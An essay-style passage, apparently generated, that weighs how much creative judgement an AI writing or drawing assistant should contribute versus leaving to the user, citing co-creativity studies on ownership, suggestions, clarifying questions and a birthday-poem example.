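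The researchers then devised a method for turning a story into musical instructions in stages. It uses five pairs of opposites: high and low, strong and weak, fast and slow, soft and hard, tense and harmonious. Someone who imagines a child chasing a butterfly might pick out "butterfly" and "joy", decide that a butterfly is delicate and agile, match those qualities to weak and fast, and ask for a quick rhythm that gets quieter. The method can also work in reverse to explain why a finished piece sounds the way it does.

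In the first experiment, 188 people wrote descriptions of music for two themes. Half used the staged method and half used a reference sheet of musical terms. The staged-method group wrote more specific descriptions and took longer. They also rated the help they got about 0.3 points higher on seven-point scales, both for effectiveness and for the control it gave them. Ratings for ease of use didn't differ significantly. In the second experiment, 60 people listened to eight AI-generated excerpts, and half of them also saw the chain of associations behind each one. Those who saw the chains found the music easier to understand and closer to its theme. The gain in understanding was larger for unconventional pieces.

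Wu and colleagues argue that a person's intent in music often takes shape through expressing, listening, comparing and revising. They cite earlier work for this but didn't test it themselves. People in their first experiment heard no music, and people in the second heard music made from strangers' descriptions, so nobody could change their mind after hearing a piece based on their own idea.

The results fit the target view about as well. The researchers concluded from the survey that users "know what to express, but not how to express it musically", which is a problem of translation. They also recommend that people clarify their intent first and that the AI then carry it out, so the intent would be settled before there was anything to hear.

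### Wishes the assistant has induced

The main objection to this view is that the daughter may simply get used to what the assistant keeps writing. This could happen by accident if the assistant tended to write about gardens and users warmed to the subject.

The design studies make the worry more serious. Petra said that the new plan made "much more sense", but Quist, her teacher, had drawn it. In the train experiment, all nine designers had the idea of collecting newspapers separately, and all nine presented it as original. In an earlier study with the same brief, 21 students had the same idea. Yet the information available to the designers included the fact that newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents. Feeling that an idea is your own is evidently weak evidence that nobody led you to it.

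One reply is that no assistant can avoid influencing the user. "Why don't Snow and Abilene get along?", one of Kreminski and Chung's examples, implies that two characters have quarrelled. "Comic or tender?" leaves out the plain poem that the daughter ended up with. The reply is a fair answer to the claim that questions are neutral, but an assistant can still influence the user too much.

Collingwood's account supports a better reply. He thought that someone trying to clarify a particular feeling has no use for a different one, however similar: "Nothing will serve as a substitute." So the daughter can reject a draft because it isn't what she feels, even if she couldn't have said beforehand what she felt. Collingwood also thought that a reader who understands a poem expresses her own emotions through the poet's words, which become hers. The tomato poem could therefore be the daughter's in that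 sense, although she wrote none of it. But comparing a draft with what she feels helps only with choices she has feelings about, and a tired user may accept a draft that is only close to what they feel.

Designers can make it easier to reject what an assistant offers. Patchwork's users can delete a question whose premise they dislike, and Kreminski and Chung warn that leading questions may create new fixations if people don't feel free to reject them. Keeping earlier versions would let the daughter go back to the tender draft without having to argue for it.

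Simon (2008) found that preferences that shift while people make a decision soon return to their starting level, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If the same is true of poems, an afternoon with an assistant is unlikely to change the daughter's taste permanently, but she might print the card while the effect lasts and give it to her mother after it has worn off. An assistant could also suggest that she read the poem again the next day. If she still prefers it then, that is better evidence than her delight on first reading, though it doesn't show whether she would have been as happy with the poem about the driving.

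### How often people arrive without a clear aim

Nobody in this research has measured how often users arrive without a clear aim. Kreminski and Chung say users "rarely" arrive with one, but give no counts, and their testers were playing with a tool for inventing worlds, where having no plan is part of the fun. The 17 commissioned artists were describing their clients, whom the researchers didn't interview. In the music survey, only 13 of the 194 responses were too unclear to classify, so most people could at least produce an idea when asked for one. In the two-week painting study, five of the ten artists mainly set the program's target themselves, while two mainly relied on its guesses. This suggests that many of them wanted to choose the direction, though it doesn't prove that their aims were settled.

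Interviews with four painters can show that some people work this way and what it is like, but not how common it is among painters, let alone among people who want a quick birthday poem. The interviewers also asked how the artists' initial ideas had evolved, which encourages answers that describe change. Dorst and Cross caution that designers' later accounts of their own creative moments may be unreliable, which is one reason they recorded people at work.

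Chat logs don't rely on users' memories, but they don't show what prompted each new request. The WildChat user who kept revising the story of Meredith Lexington may have thought of the magical scarf because of the previous version, or may have had it in mind all along.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. People would write down what they wanted from a poem before seeing anything, and researchers would then randomly assign them different first drafts. If people with similar wishes chose similar final poems whatever draft they saw first, the drafts helped them find something fairly stable. If their final choices followed the first draft, the drafts supplied part of the intent. Asking them again a week later what they wanted would show how much of that intent lasted.

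## The view that the assistant should contribute judgement of its own

The daughter had asked only for something funny about the garden, and the assistant came up with the tomatoes that reminded her of her father. Some people think an assistant should deliberately contribute ideas like this. They say that when a request leaves a choice open, the assistant should make a definite and sometimes surprising one, as a good poet would. A creative choice that the person didn't ask for is a contribution, whether the assistant makes it outright or only proposes it.

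### No poem is neutral

An assistant can't avoid making choices by writing a poem in no particular style, because every poem has a style. Plain unrhymed verse is as much a style as rhyming couplets, and a guest who expected couplets would notice. The poem also has to have a length, a first line and some attitude to turning seventy. Similarly, a picture of "a tree" has to show some kind of tree in some kind of light.

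Assistants usually fall back on the most predictable reading. This is still a choice, though it seems neutral because few people would question it, and it suits fewer people than one might think. Suppose the request leaves five things open, and on each of them three in five people prefer the same option. If those preferences are independent, a poem that takes the popular option every time gives only about 8% of people everything they wanted ($0.6^5$). The poem is also likely to be dull, because a birthday poem should be about one woman, and the guests learn very little about her from lines that would suit anyone's mother.

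This argument shows that the assistant can't avoid choosing, but not that it should choose boldly. Every combination other than the predictable one suits even fewer people, since switching just one of the five choices lowers the figure to about 5%. An assistant that knows nothing else about the daughter is therefore most likely to match her wishes by being predictable.

### The value of a draft she can refuse

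A better reason is that people can recognise something good that they couldn't have asked for. Suppose a safe poem is worth 0.7 to the daughter. A bolder one has a 30% chance of being exactly right and worth 1, and a 70% chance of being worth 0.2. The bold poem is worth 0.44 on average, so an assistant that could send only one poem should send the safe one. But if she sees both and keeps the one she prefers, she averages 0.79, because she gets 1 three times in ten and 0.7 the rest of the time. Even after subtracting 0.05 for the effort of reading a second draft, her average is 0.74, which is still better than the safe poem alone.

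The bold poem is only worth writing here because she can turn it down. If she accepted it without considering anything else, the value would fall back to 0.44. The bold poem also has to succeed reasonably often. If it had a one in twenty chance of being exactly right, the two drafts together would be worth 0.715 before subtracting the time she spends reading both, and less than the safe poem alone after subtracting it.

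### What one patron left to her painters

People already pay for someone else's judgement when they hire an editor or commission an artist. Isabella d'Este, marchioness of Mantua around 1500, commissioned paintings for her private study, and her letters show how much freedom one patron could give or withhold.

Isabella d'Este sent Perugino a written account and a small drawing of the scene she wanted. Her letter, reproduced in translation by Italian Renaissance Learning Resources, allowed him to leave out some figures if the picture was too crowded, provided he kept the four main ones, "but do not add anything to them". *Isabella d'Este Collects*, also from Italian Renaissance Learning Resources, quotes a letter in which she told another artist to paint whatever he liked inside the cupboards, as long as it wasn't ugly. If it was, he would have to repaint it at his own expense. When Giovanni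 Bellini refused to add a St Jerome to her Nativity, she gave way, provided the picture was worthy of his reputation and fitted her measurements.

No single level of adventurousness in an assistant would have suited her. The arrangement for the cupboards is the best model for an assistant, because the painter was free to decide what to do and the patron could reject the result. Repainting was expensive for him, but an assistant can redo a poem in seconds, so it can take risks more easily.

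Another weakness in the comparison is that Isabella d'Este knew Leonardo's work and wanted more of it. In Italian Renaissance Learning Resources' *Isabella d'Este asks Leonardo for a work*, she reminds him that he once drew her portrait and says she has long wanted "something by your hand". The daughter probably opened the assistant because it was convenient, so her request is much weaker evidence that she wants it to use its own taste.

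### How a drawing program decides what to add

Researchers use the term co-creativity for creative work in which a person and a computer both shape the result. Kantosalo and Toivonen (2016) summarise four roles that Lubart proposed for the computer in 2005. As a nanny, it manages the user's time and takes over routine tasks such as saving files. As a pen-pal, it helps the artist exchange information with an audience or co-authors. As a coach, it suggests techniques for having ideas, and as a colleague, it contributes ideas itself. A coach might have told the daughter to list ten things her mother grows, but only a colleague would have put tomatoes in the poem. Kantosalo and Toivonen object that the list reflects a habit of treating the computer as a tool instead of a creator.

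*AI Drawing Partner* (Davis and Rafner, 2025) describes a program that acts as a colleague. It shares a canvas with the user, and they mostly take turns. When the user has stopped drawing for three seconds, the program treats the turn as finished and compares the new lines with those from the previous turn, using the Fréchet distance to measure how far apart they are. If a person walked along one line and a dog along the other, without either turning back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest leash that would let them both reach the end. When the lines are similar enough, the program treats them as part of a repeating pattern and continues it.

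The program also passes the drawing to a neural network that recognises sketches. If the network is more than 30% confident that it has identified an object, the program draws its own version of that object. It can draw roughly 110 objects, and if the identified one isn't among them, it draws the one whose name is closest in meaning. It can also reuse the user's lines by moving, rotating, resizing or roughening them. When the user votes for one of these line-based responses, the program becomes more likely to choose it again. If the user votes against a response, the program stops drawing immediately.

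None of these steps estimates whether an addition would improve the picture. Davis and Rafner mention that developers could add aesthetic evaluation later. For now, the user's votes supply most of the judgement about what the program adds. Davis, an experienced artist, was the only user in their case study of ten five-minute sessions, so the study can't show how other people would react.

### How people respond to ideas they didn't ask for

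*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 papers on artistic systems, published between 2015 and 2023. It classed the systems in 29 of them as proactive, meaning that they made the next move without waiting for an instruction. The most common kind of proactive behaviour, found in 23 papers, was to suggest or pursue a new direction. One virtual dancer, for example, varied its moves when its human partner repeated a gesture for too long.

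In most of the studies, users disagreed about whether the assistant's own contributions helped. Some liked getting ideas and feedback, while others were frustrated when a system made changes that went against their intentions. In one writing study, people who thought of the system as a "proposer" welcomed its suggestions, but those who thought of it as a "transcriber" found them distracting. The suggestions were especially unwelcome in argumentative writing, where people already had opinions. The stage of the work also mattered in another study, where designers used a program's more novel suggestions to transform a sketch and its less novel ones for finishing touches.

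Explanations also affected how people reacted. One robot sometimes reversed people's ideas without giving a reason, which they found dismissive. Users of another system were more accepting when they understood why it had done something, even if it had altered their own drawing.

Many users said they wanted more control, but in 28 of the 62 papers they couldn't change or remove what the system had added. Some of their annoyance may have come from that restriction, which doesn't affect someone who can delete a verse. The review also covers few systems built on large language models. Better suggestions might satisfy some of the users who complained, though users with a different plan wouldn't want even an excellent idea.

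### Ideas that impress judges

An assistant's contributions are only worth having if some of them are good. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how good AI ideas become when two AI agents work on them together. The tasks were to solve two workplace problems, about canteen food and disruptive staff parties, and to suggest creative ways for society to save water, in answers of 50 to 100 words each.

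The experiment had four conditions. In the first, one GPT-4 agent proposed an idea and another scored its creativity out of ten and suggested improvements. The first agent revised the idea until it scored ten, which took about four exchanges. In the second condition, both agents criticised and rewrote each other's work until one of them judged that it deserved a ten. In the third, a single agent answered once. In the fourth, 102 pairs of people worked together in an online chatroom. Three trained judges rated all 1,212 answers.

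Both kinds of AI pair beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in every task. Luan and colleagues report $F$ statistics, which can be converted into a standard effect size:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{F \times df_1}{F \times df_1 + df_2}$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in scores associated with the four conditions, $df_1$ is the number of conditions minus one, and $df_2$ is the number of answers minus the number of conditions. For creativity on the first workplace problem, $F$ was 53.76 with 3 and 398 degrees of freedom, so $\eta^2$ is about 0.29.

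| Problem | Creativity | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First workplace problem | 29% | 53% | 4% |
| Second workplace problem | 20% | 41% | 2% |
| Saving water | 39% | 41% | 17% |

The effects on creativity and novelty are large, but they cover all four conditions together, so they don't isolate the gap between AI pairs and human pairs. The results for usefulness were mixed. On the second workplace problem, only the single agent's ideas were significantly more useful than those of the human pairs.

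Revision may explain much of the AI pairs' success. They kept rewriting until an answer earned top marks for creativity, one of the judges' criteria, while the single agent had one attempt. The experiment didn't test a single agent redrafting its own work, so it can't show that a second agent was necessary. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably do better.

The result suggests that the daughter's assistant should criticise and redraft a poem before showing it to her. It doesn't show that she would like the poem, because nobody in the experiment had requested the ideas being judged. They were for an imaginary workplace and for society in general. Three judges could find a birthday poem highly original without knowing that its joke about growing old together would upset her recently widowed mother. They would also reward it for differing from the other entries, which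 her mother won't read.

### Whether people do better with AI

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, compare people working with AI to people working alone. They usually report Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies of creative tasks and found that people with AI did better than people working alone ($g = 0.27$). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 61% of those working alone. AI by itself was about as creative as people ($g = -0.05$, not a significant difference).

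*Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* covers 44 studies and reports a larger benefit from working with AI ($g = 0.54$), especially for non-experts, but warns of possible publication bias.

A harder test is whether people working with AI outperform whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on all kinds of tasks. People with AI outperformed people alone ($g = 0.53$) but did worse than the better of the two working separately ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and the researchers don't say whether it holds for creative work. It may not, since human–AI teams did best on creative tasks in their 2024 meta-analysis, according to Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*. In the newer analysis, teams did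 better when people and AI divided the work between them.

The daughter may introduce mistakes into the poem, but she should still help write it, because she wants to give it to her mother and knows things about her mother that the assistant doesn't. Leaving the poem entirely to the assistant would make sense if the aim were to win over a panel of judges.

### Whose taste it is

An assistant's preferences come from its training data and from the people whose verdicts shaped its reward model, so one could object that it has no judgement of its own to contribute. But an editor's taste also came from somewhere, and writers still find it useful. The origin of a choice matters less than whether it responds to the request. If the daughter mentioned that her mother drove lorries for thirty years, a thoughtful assistant would probably write about the road, and one that still wrote about tomatoes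 would only be repeating its default style.

The number of users is a bigger problem. A human poet who likes gardens puts them into a few dozen poems a year, while an assistant with a billion users could put them into millions. Each family would see only its own poem and might think it charmingly specific. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026) finds only a small loss of variety in pooled studies, but predicts that the effect will matter when so many people use similar systems. A surprising choice also stops being surprising if everyone gets it, so an assistant that contributes ideas has to vary them from person to person.

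An assistant's suggestions can also steer the daughter, either by pushing her towards a result for reasons unrelated to what she wants or by keeping her from considering something she would have preferred. Offering several options doesn't necessarily prevent this. Singh and colleagues describe a writing tool that offers five directions for a story and lets the writer choose only among those. They class this as limited control because the system has already determined what is possible. Similarly, offering the daughter five openings that are all tender could steer her as effectively as offering one.

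### Proposing a choice or making it

Much of the worry about steering depends on whether the assistant proposes a choice or makes it without telling her. She can easily say no if it asks whether she'd like a poem about the tomatoes, but if it writes one without asking, she may never realise there was a decision to make.

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) compared several ways an assistant can contribute. They asked 486 people to think of new uses for car parts such as cameras and speakers. One group typed an idea of up to ten words and could edit GPT-4.1's rewrite of it. Another group received facts and analogies from the model and developed their ideas by answering its questions. A third got suggestions to work from, and a control group had no help. Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas.

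Compared with working alone, rewriting improved quality the most, by about 0.55 standard deviations. Questions improved it by 0.36, and suggestions made no significant difference. But the rewritten ideas were more alike than those from the question group, and people felt less ownership of them. The questions took more effort but helped people develop their ideas further. One participant started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls and, after learning from the model that the cameras could work in low light, developed a security system.

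Participants could see the rewrites, yet in the 20 conversations the researchers examined from that group, 90% of participants simply accepted the new version. Some may have done so because it was better, and people paid to reinvent car speakers have less at stake than a daughter writing for her mother. Still, showing people a choice evidently doesn't guarantee that they will think about it. This weakens the case for bold drafts, which depends on people rejecting the bad ones.

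An assistant can make it easier for the user to reject its choices by proposing them first. In one mode, AI Drawing Partner shows the lines it is about to draw and waits for the user to vote for or against them. This works less well for a poem, because few users would want to approve every word. The assistant could instead write the whole poem and briefly point out the one or two choices most likely to matter, with an alternative for each.

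The assistant should be most careful to point out facts it has made up. A daughter who asks for a poem about her mother can hear whether it rhymes, and she knows whether her mother grows tomatoes. But someone who asks for a poem about a retiring colleague may not know whether he really kept bees, and could read the assistant's invention aloud to people who do.

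## The view that creative decisions should stay with the person

The daughter could write the poem herself and ask the assistant only for help along the way, such as a rhyme for "tomatoes" or a second opinion on the last stanza. She would decide what the poem was about and how it ended, and if she liked a clumsy line, the assistant would leave it alone. Deference means following a person's style in this way, even where the assistant would have chosen differently.

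The case for restraint applies even when the assistant writes well. A birthday poem is something a daughter says to her mother, and it becomes less her own with each decision the assistant makes for her.

### Counting the decisions in a text

Kreminski (2024), in *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing*, argues that writing for readers mostly serves to convey the author's intent, and that the work of writing consists of making decisions. A 1,500-word piece takes at least roughly 1,500 decisions. Grammar forces a few of the words, but the writer also has to settle matters like tone and the order of events, so the total is usually much higher. Before AI, hardly anyone could make a piece longer without deciding which words to add. Now a person can type one sentence and get an essay that contains very little of their intent per word. Kreminski calls this the "dearth of the author".

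The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) made a similar argument in the *New Yorker*, in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. Chiang argues that art results from making many choices. A 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices and a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred, so the program has to make the other 99%. It can average other writers' choices, which makes the prose bland, or copy one writer's choices, which makes it derivative.

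Chiang thinks the small choices in writing matter too, so a person who makes a hundred large ones and leaves the rest to an AI hasn't made all the choices that matter. If someone replaced every sentence of a good thriller with another that meant the same thing, the plot would stay the same, but the book probably wouldn't be as entertaining.

By this count, the daughter's nine-word request gives her about a tenth of the choices in a ninety-word poem. If she adds 36 words about her father's tomatoes and what not to joke about, her share rises to half. The problem is therefore much easier to fix in a short poem than in a novel. Chiang doubts that companies want to sell a writing program that takes as much effort to use as writing the novel would.

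The counts are crude. Chiang allows for unconscious choices, so it isn't a strong objection that Boucher, an artist who replied to Chiang in a blog post, reports being barely aware of making any choices when writing or painting goes well. A bigger problem is that some decisions matter more than others. "Tomatoes" settles most of what the poem is about, but it counts the same as "the", which settles almost nothing.

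Chiang also makes an argument that doesn't depend on counting choices. During the Paris Olympics, Google ran a commercial in which a father used its Gemini assistant to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Google withdrew the commercial after a backlash. The girl would probably have written a letter much like countless others, but Chiang argues that its value to her and the athlete would have come from her meaning it. Similarly, an apology can matter to the person receiving it even though many people have said "I'm sorry" before.

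This seems obvious for apologies, and it applies fairly well to birthday poems. Chiang called AI fiction "terrible" in 2024, and models have improved enormously since, but better verse doesn't refute an argument about who meant the words.

### What people keep and what they hand over

In an early experiment, people who drew with an AI always wanted to lead. Oh and colleagues (2018) built DuetDraw, a program for drawing pictures with an AI, and had 30 people think aloud while using it. The participants wanted the AI to explain its intentions, but only when they asked. Yet they were more content when it gave detailed instructions, and they enjoyed drawing with it even though they found it hard to predict or control.

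People might be readier to follow a more capable AI, but a study from autumn 2026 found little sign of this. Shi, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *CommSketch*, gave 24 people with design experience half an hour to invent toasters on a tablet. A chatbot could interpret their sketches, discuss them and generate pictures. For half the designers, it also received a transcript of what they said while drawing. The researchers then sorted each idea by how it had developed:

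| Class | How the idea developed |
|---|---|
| Human-only | The designer used nothing from the AI |
| Human-led | The designer set the direction and took what suited it |
| Co-evolution | The designer and the AI built on each other's contributions |
| AI-led | The designer mainly accepted the AI's direction |

One designer drew a toaster shaped like a yellow bus, which the AI mistook for a vehicle. The designer corrected it, listed the toaster's features and asked for a picture, so the idea was human-led. Shi and colleagues classed another case as co-evolution. In that case, a designer drew a freezer with a toaster on top and asked how to combine the two. The AI's suggestions included managing the heat between them, and the designer asked for a prototype that used the suggestions.

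Neither AI-led nor human-only was any designer's most frequent class. Co-evolution was the most frequent for four of the twelve designers who could speak to the AI and one of the twelve who couldn't. That first group rated the AI as better aligned with their intent, with a median of 6 out of 7 against 3.5. Ratings of ownership didn't differ significantly, at 6 and 5.5, though a real difference could easily go undetected in groups of twelve.

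The setup made it easy for the designers to lead, because each began with a blank canvas and the AI offered an interpretation only when they opened the chatbot. Still, they mostly had the AI render ideas they had already started, since generating images made up 77% of their uses of AI in one group and 86% in the other.

Writers seem to make a similar distinction. Those in *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) were more interested in feedback that would help them write better than in good text. But *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier collection of 1,445 writing sessions in which people accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they requested from GPT-3, while still writing 72.6% of the final text themselves.

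Genre and experience probably both matter, but the evidence is thin. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study in which people felt less ownership of AI-generated creative writing, such as poems, than of technical writing, such as emails. Kreminski argues that experienced writers often reject a machine's choices because they have a trained ear and dislike cliché, while novices may treat the machine as an authority and let it decide more. This is a plausible reading of earlier studies, but Kreminski didn't test it. If it's right, novices, who most need help, are also the most likely to lose control over creative decisions.

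### Choices prompted by a suggestion

It isn't always obvious whose decision something was. In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) had 20 people at a large software company edit two images for about 15 minutes each. For one image, participants decided what to change and an AI made the edits they described. For the other, a program called Roop suggested edits, which participants could accept, reject or redirect, and they could also request their own.

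Participants rated their part in the creative decisions from 1 to 7, where 1 meant that the AI had made all of them. The median was 5 when participants started the edits and 4 when the AI suggested them. Fourteen people gave themselves less credit with suggestions, four gave themselves more, and two reported no change. One said that with suggestions the job was "to approve or disapprove". The two tasks also had different images and target moods, which may account for some of the gap.

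Yet a suggestion didn't always take the decision away. One participant added yellow boots after the AI generated a yellow dress, and considered them their own choice, though they acknowledged that the dress had inspired the colour. Another already wanted to change a person's outfit and realised from the alternatives that both the top and the trousers should change. These two accounts don't show how often people feel this way, but they fit the daughter's case, in which the assistant put tomatoes in a comic poem and she decided that the poem should be about her mother looking after them.

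Eleven participants distinguished asking for something from deciding how it looked. One wanted zombies but had no particular kind in mind. Another was glad to let the AI supply small details. But a third asked for water and, when it didn't look as intended, felt that the AI had taken over a design decision. Chiang is therefore right that small choices can matter, but not all of them matter to the person.

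Roop also kept a record of how much each participant had done to each part of the image. For most edits it used a simple count:

$$c = T + V + M + R + A$$

Here $T$ is the number of chat messages the person sent about that part, $V$ is the number of suggestions they previewed, and $M$ is the number of times they asked for more suggestions like one of those. $R$ is 1 if they rejected a suggestion, and $A$ is 1 if they applied one. Someone who sent four messages, previewed three suggestions and applied one would score 8. The researchers used the scores to colour a map of the image and asked participants whether it matched their own sense of who had done what.

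Participants who put effort into correcting the AI often didn't claim credit for the result. One went back and forth with the AI over a road, got frustrated and accepted what it had drawn ("you win"), then credited the road to the AI. Another, who had repeatedly redirected unsuitable suggestions for a street, felt that this was "doing the heavy lifting" and claimed more of the credit. The two described similar amounts of work but differed in whether their corrections had got them what they wanted.

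That is a difficulty for any argument based on counting decisions, including Kreminski's ratio. A daughter who asks for eleven revisions and settles for the twelfth draft out of exhaustion has made many decisions, but the poem may reflect less of her intent than a poem she got right with a single remark.

### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

A person can also put their name to work that doesn't feel like theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each participant wrote one card unaided, edited up to 30 words of a card written by GPT-3, chose another from a set of three, and was given the last. They then marked on a slider from "me" to "AI" who each text should belong to.

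All three kinds of AI-written card felt much less like the participants' own than the card they had written themselves, with no significant differences among the three. But when participants published the cards on a website with a blank space for the author, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for each kind. Fine-tuning the model on participants' own writing made no significant difference to how much a card felt like their own. One participant worried that readers would be offended that someone couldn't be bothered to write.

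In a follow-up, 96 people received two cards and were told that one was by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written both. This time participants picked the author or authors from a list, and 71 named the AI, while 79 named the human. The blank space probably explains much of the earlier failure to credit the AI, since people credited it far more often once they saw it as an option, though a quarter still left it out. Participants also felt that a card was more their own when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought Sasha had.

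Both experiments date from 2022, and models now write much better postcards. Later work supports the link between doing less of the writing and feeling less ownership of it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites studies in which people felt less ownership when the AI wrote than when it edited, and less when it suggested paragraphs than when it suggested sentences. As its title indicates, getting people to write longer prompts can restore some of that feeling, which fits Kreminski's argument.

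Bui and colleagues reused the sliders in a much larger experiment in 2026. They asked 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing either a thank-you letter or a private reflection on things they were grateful for. About half got suggestions from GPT-4o for continuing their sentences, while the rest got only questions from it, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby.

On the ownership slider, people who got questions credited themselves with a larger share, but the type of help explained only about 2% of the variation. The type of help didn't significantly affect who they thought had been in control or had led, or a separate rating of how much the text felt like their own. Among people writing letters, whose situation was closest to the daughter's, even the difference on the slider wasn't significant. The experiment therefore gives weak support to the idea that restraint protects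 ownership. Participants weren't asked whose name they would put on the letter, so the experiment doesn't test the habit of signing AI text.

### People who don't want to be authors

Many people who ask for a birthday poem want only the finished poem. *Collage is the New Writing* (2024) asks designers to consider when writing is really about "getting text", which is probably the case for a verse on a party invitation. Chiang also accepts that some writing only needs to exist.

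Chiang's own example of greeting cards suggests that the difficulty lies in passing off someone else's words as one's own. Plenty of people send a shop-bought card, and the recipient knows they didn't write the verse, but copying it out by hand as if it were one's own would feel dishonest. By that standard, the daughter can give her mother an AI poem with a clear conscience if her mother knows where it came from. The postcard experiments suggest that many people wouldn't mention the source unless prompted.

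Requiring the assistant to hold back can also contradict the view itself, because whether to write the poem herself is one of the daughter's decisions too. If she asks for a finished poem and the assistant replies with a worksheet about her feelings, it has overruled her on the biggest decision. Under a sensible version of the view, she can delegate as much as she likes, and the assistant is at fault only when it makes a decision she would have wanted to make.

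### Selecting and directing as creative work

A photographer doesn't draw the picture, and a film director may not appear in the film, operate the camera or write the script. Boucher points out that making a picture with AI involves choosing the people in it, their expressions, the weather and which lens to imagine. *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observes that even choosing what to re-share on social media has come to count as creative.

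The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, an early image generator, to arrive at 20 for a gallery exhibition. Despite the title of the essay, Chiang concedes that someone who controlled an image that finely, through tens of thousands of words of instructions, could deserve to be called an artist. The disagreement is then mostly about how much selecting and directing a person has to do.

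Choosing among a few finished options doesn't seem to give people much sense of control. In the postcard experiment, people who picked one card from three felt no more in control of its content than when they had no choice. Changing up to 30 words did make them feel more in control. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) likewise notes that people may feel a text is less theirs even if they requested it and made the final decisions. So an assistant that offers the daughter three finished poems gives her back little control over the writing. She has much more when she rejects a draft for sounding like a funeral reading and says what the next one should be about.

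### People who can't do it alone

Holding back is easy to recommend when an assistant's user can already write or draw. A café owner who can't draw gets no logo from an assistant that leaves the drawing to her, and keeping every creative decision does little to make up for that.

The gratitude experiment shows that withholding suggested wording can have drawbacks even for people who could manage alone. Participants who got suggested wording rated the system as more usable than those who got questions, and their balance of positive and negative feelings improved, while the other group's didn't. Some people overlooked the questions. One would expect restraint to help in private reflection, where the benefit is supposed to come from the thinking. But the researchers measured feelings right after a single session, the two versions also differed in how quickly and where the help appeared, and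 nobody wrote without AI.

One way around the problem is for the person to supply the idea and let the AI execute it. The toaster designers did this when they used AI to turn rough sketches into presentable pictures, and one of them said drawing many ideas quickly was very hard. The café owner could do the same with a scribble of a cup and a few words about her regulars. This won't satisfy Chiang, who thinks much of the art is in the execution, but the café owner wants a sign and may not care about the art.

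Kreminski thinks tools could also lead people to make more decisions than they would have made alone. A tool can leave the decisions to the writer by offering criticism, an outline or questions instead of finished prose. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that writers felt more agency and ownership when the AI attached its comments to the relevant passages. This kind of help takes time, so it is of little use to someone who needs a finished text in ten minutes.

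### Where restraint matters most

The case is strongest when doing the work is the purpose. Chiang compares using ChatGPT for a college assignment to bringing a forklift into a weight room, where people lift weights for the exercise. The same applies to someone who writes sonnets for pleasure. Restraint also suits a novelist with an established voice, or a designer who wants a plan carried out, because an unrequested change may damage something they chose on purpose.

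Leaving creative decisions to the person also matters when the reader cares who chose the words, as with an apology, a love letter or a eulogy. A clumsy sentence written by the person may mean more to that reader than a graceful one from the assistant. Readers of a product description or a bedtime story usually don't care who chose the words, so insisting that the person choose them mostly creates extra work.

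The daughter might want both kinds of help for the same party. She could have the assistant write comic couplets for the place cards without caring who chose the rhymes, and then ask it to check the few lines she has written inside her mother's card. In the card, the assistant should correct only the spelling, even if it could write better lines.

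## Whether to ask first, make an attempt or show alternatives

Even if the daughter wants to decide for herself, the assistant has to choose how to reply to her nine-word request. It could ask whether she wants a comic poem or a tender one, write one poem and see what she thinks, or write two and let her choose. It could also tell her how it has understood the request ("a tender, rhyming poem in three stanzas about your mother's life") and let her correct that before it starts writing.

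These replies require different kinds of effort from her. If the assistant asks a question, she has to think and type before she has anything to look at. If it makes an attempt, she has to read the poem and, if it is wrong, explain why. Two drafts double the reading. A summary is quick to read, but she has to imagine the poem from it. The effort also depends on the medium. She could compare two pictures at a glance, but two ninety-word poems take most of a minute to read, and two three-minute songs take six minutes to hear.

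### Choosing what to ask

A birthday poem leaves so many choices open that an assistant needs a way to decide which ones to ask about. In 2024, Hahn and colleagues built three image assistants that used a "belief graph" to record their guesses about what the user wanted. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph includes the breakfast, the table and things the prompt doesn't mention, such as a fork, which has a 35% chance of appearing. Each item has attributes, such as the breakfast's cuisine, and each possible value of an attribute has a probability. A language model assigns these probabilities and scores every part of the graph for importance.

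The first assistant asked about whatever was both important and uncertain. It multiplied the importance score, $w$, by the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = w \times \Big(-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of each possible value. Suppose the daughter's poem is equally likely to be comic or tender, and tone has an importance of 0.9. The entropy is 1, so tone scores 0.9. If the number of stanzas is equally likely to be two, three, four or five, its entropy is 2, but its importance is only 0.1, so it scores 0.2. If the poem is 90% likely to rhyme and rhyme has an importance of 0.5, rhyme scores about 0.23. The assistant should therefore ask about tone, even though it is less certain about the number of stanzas.

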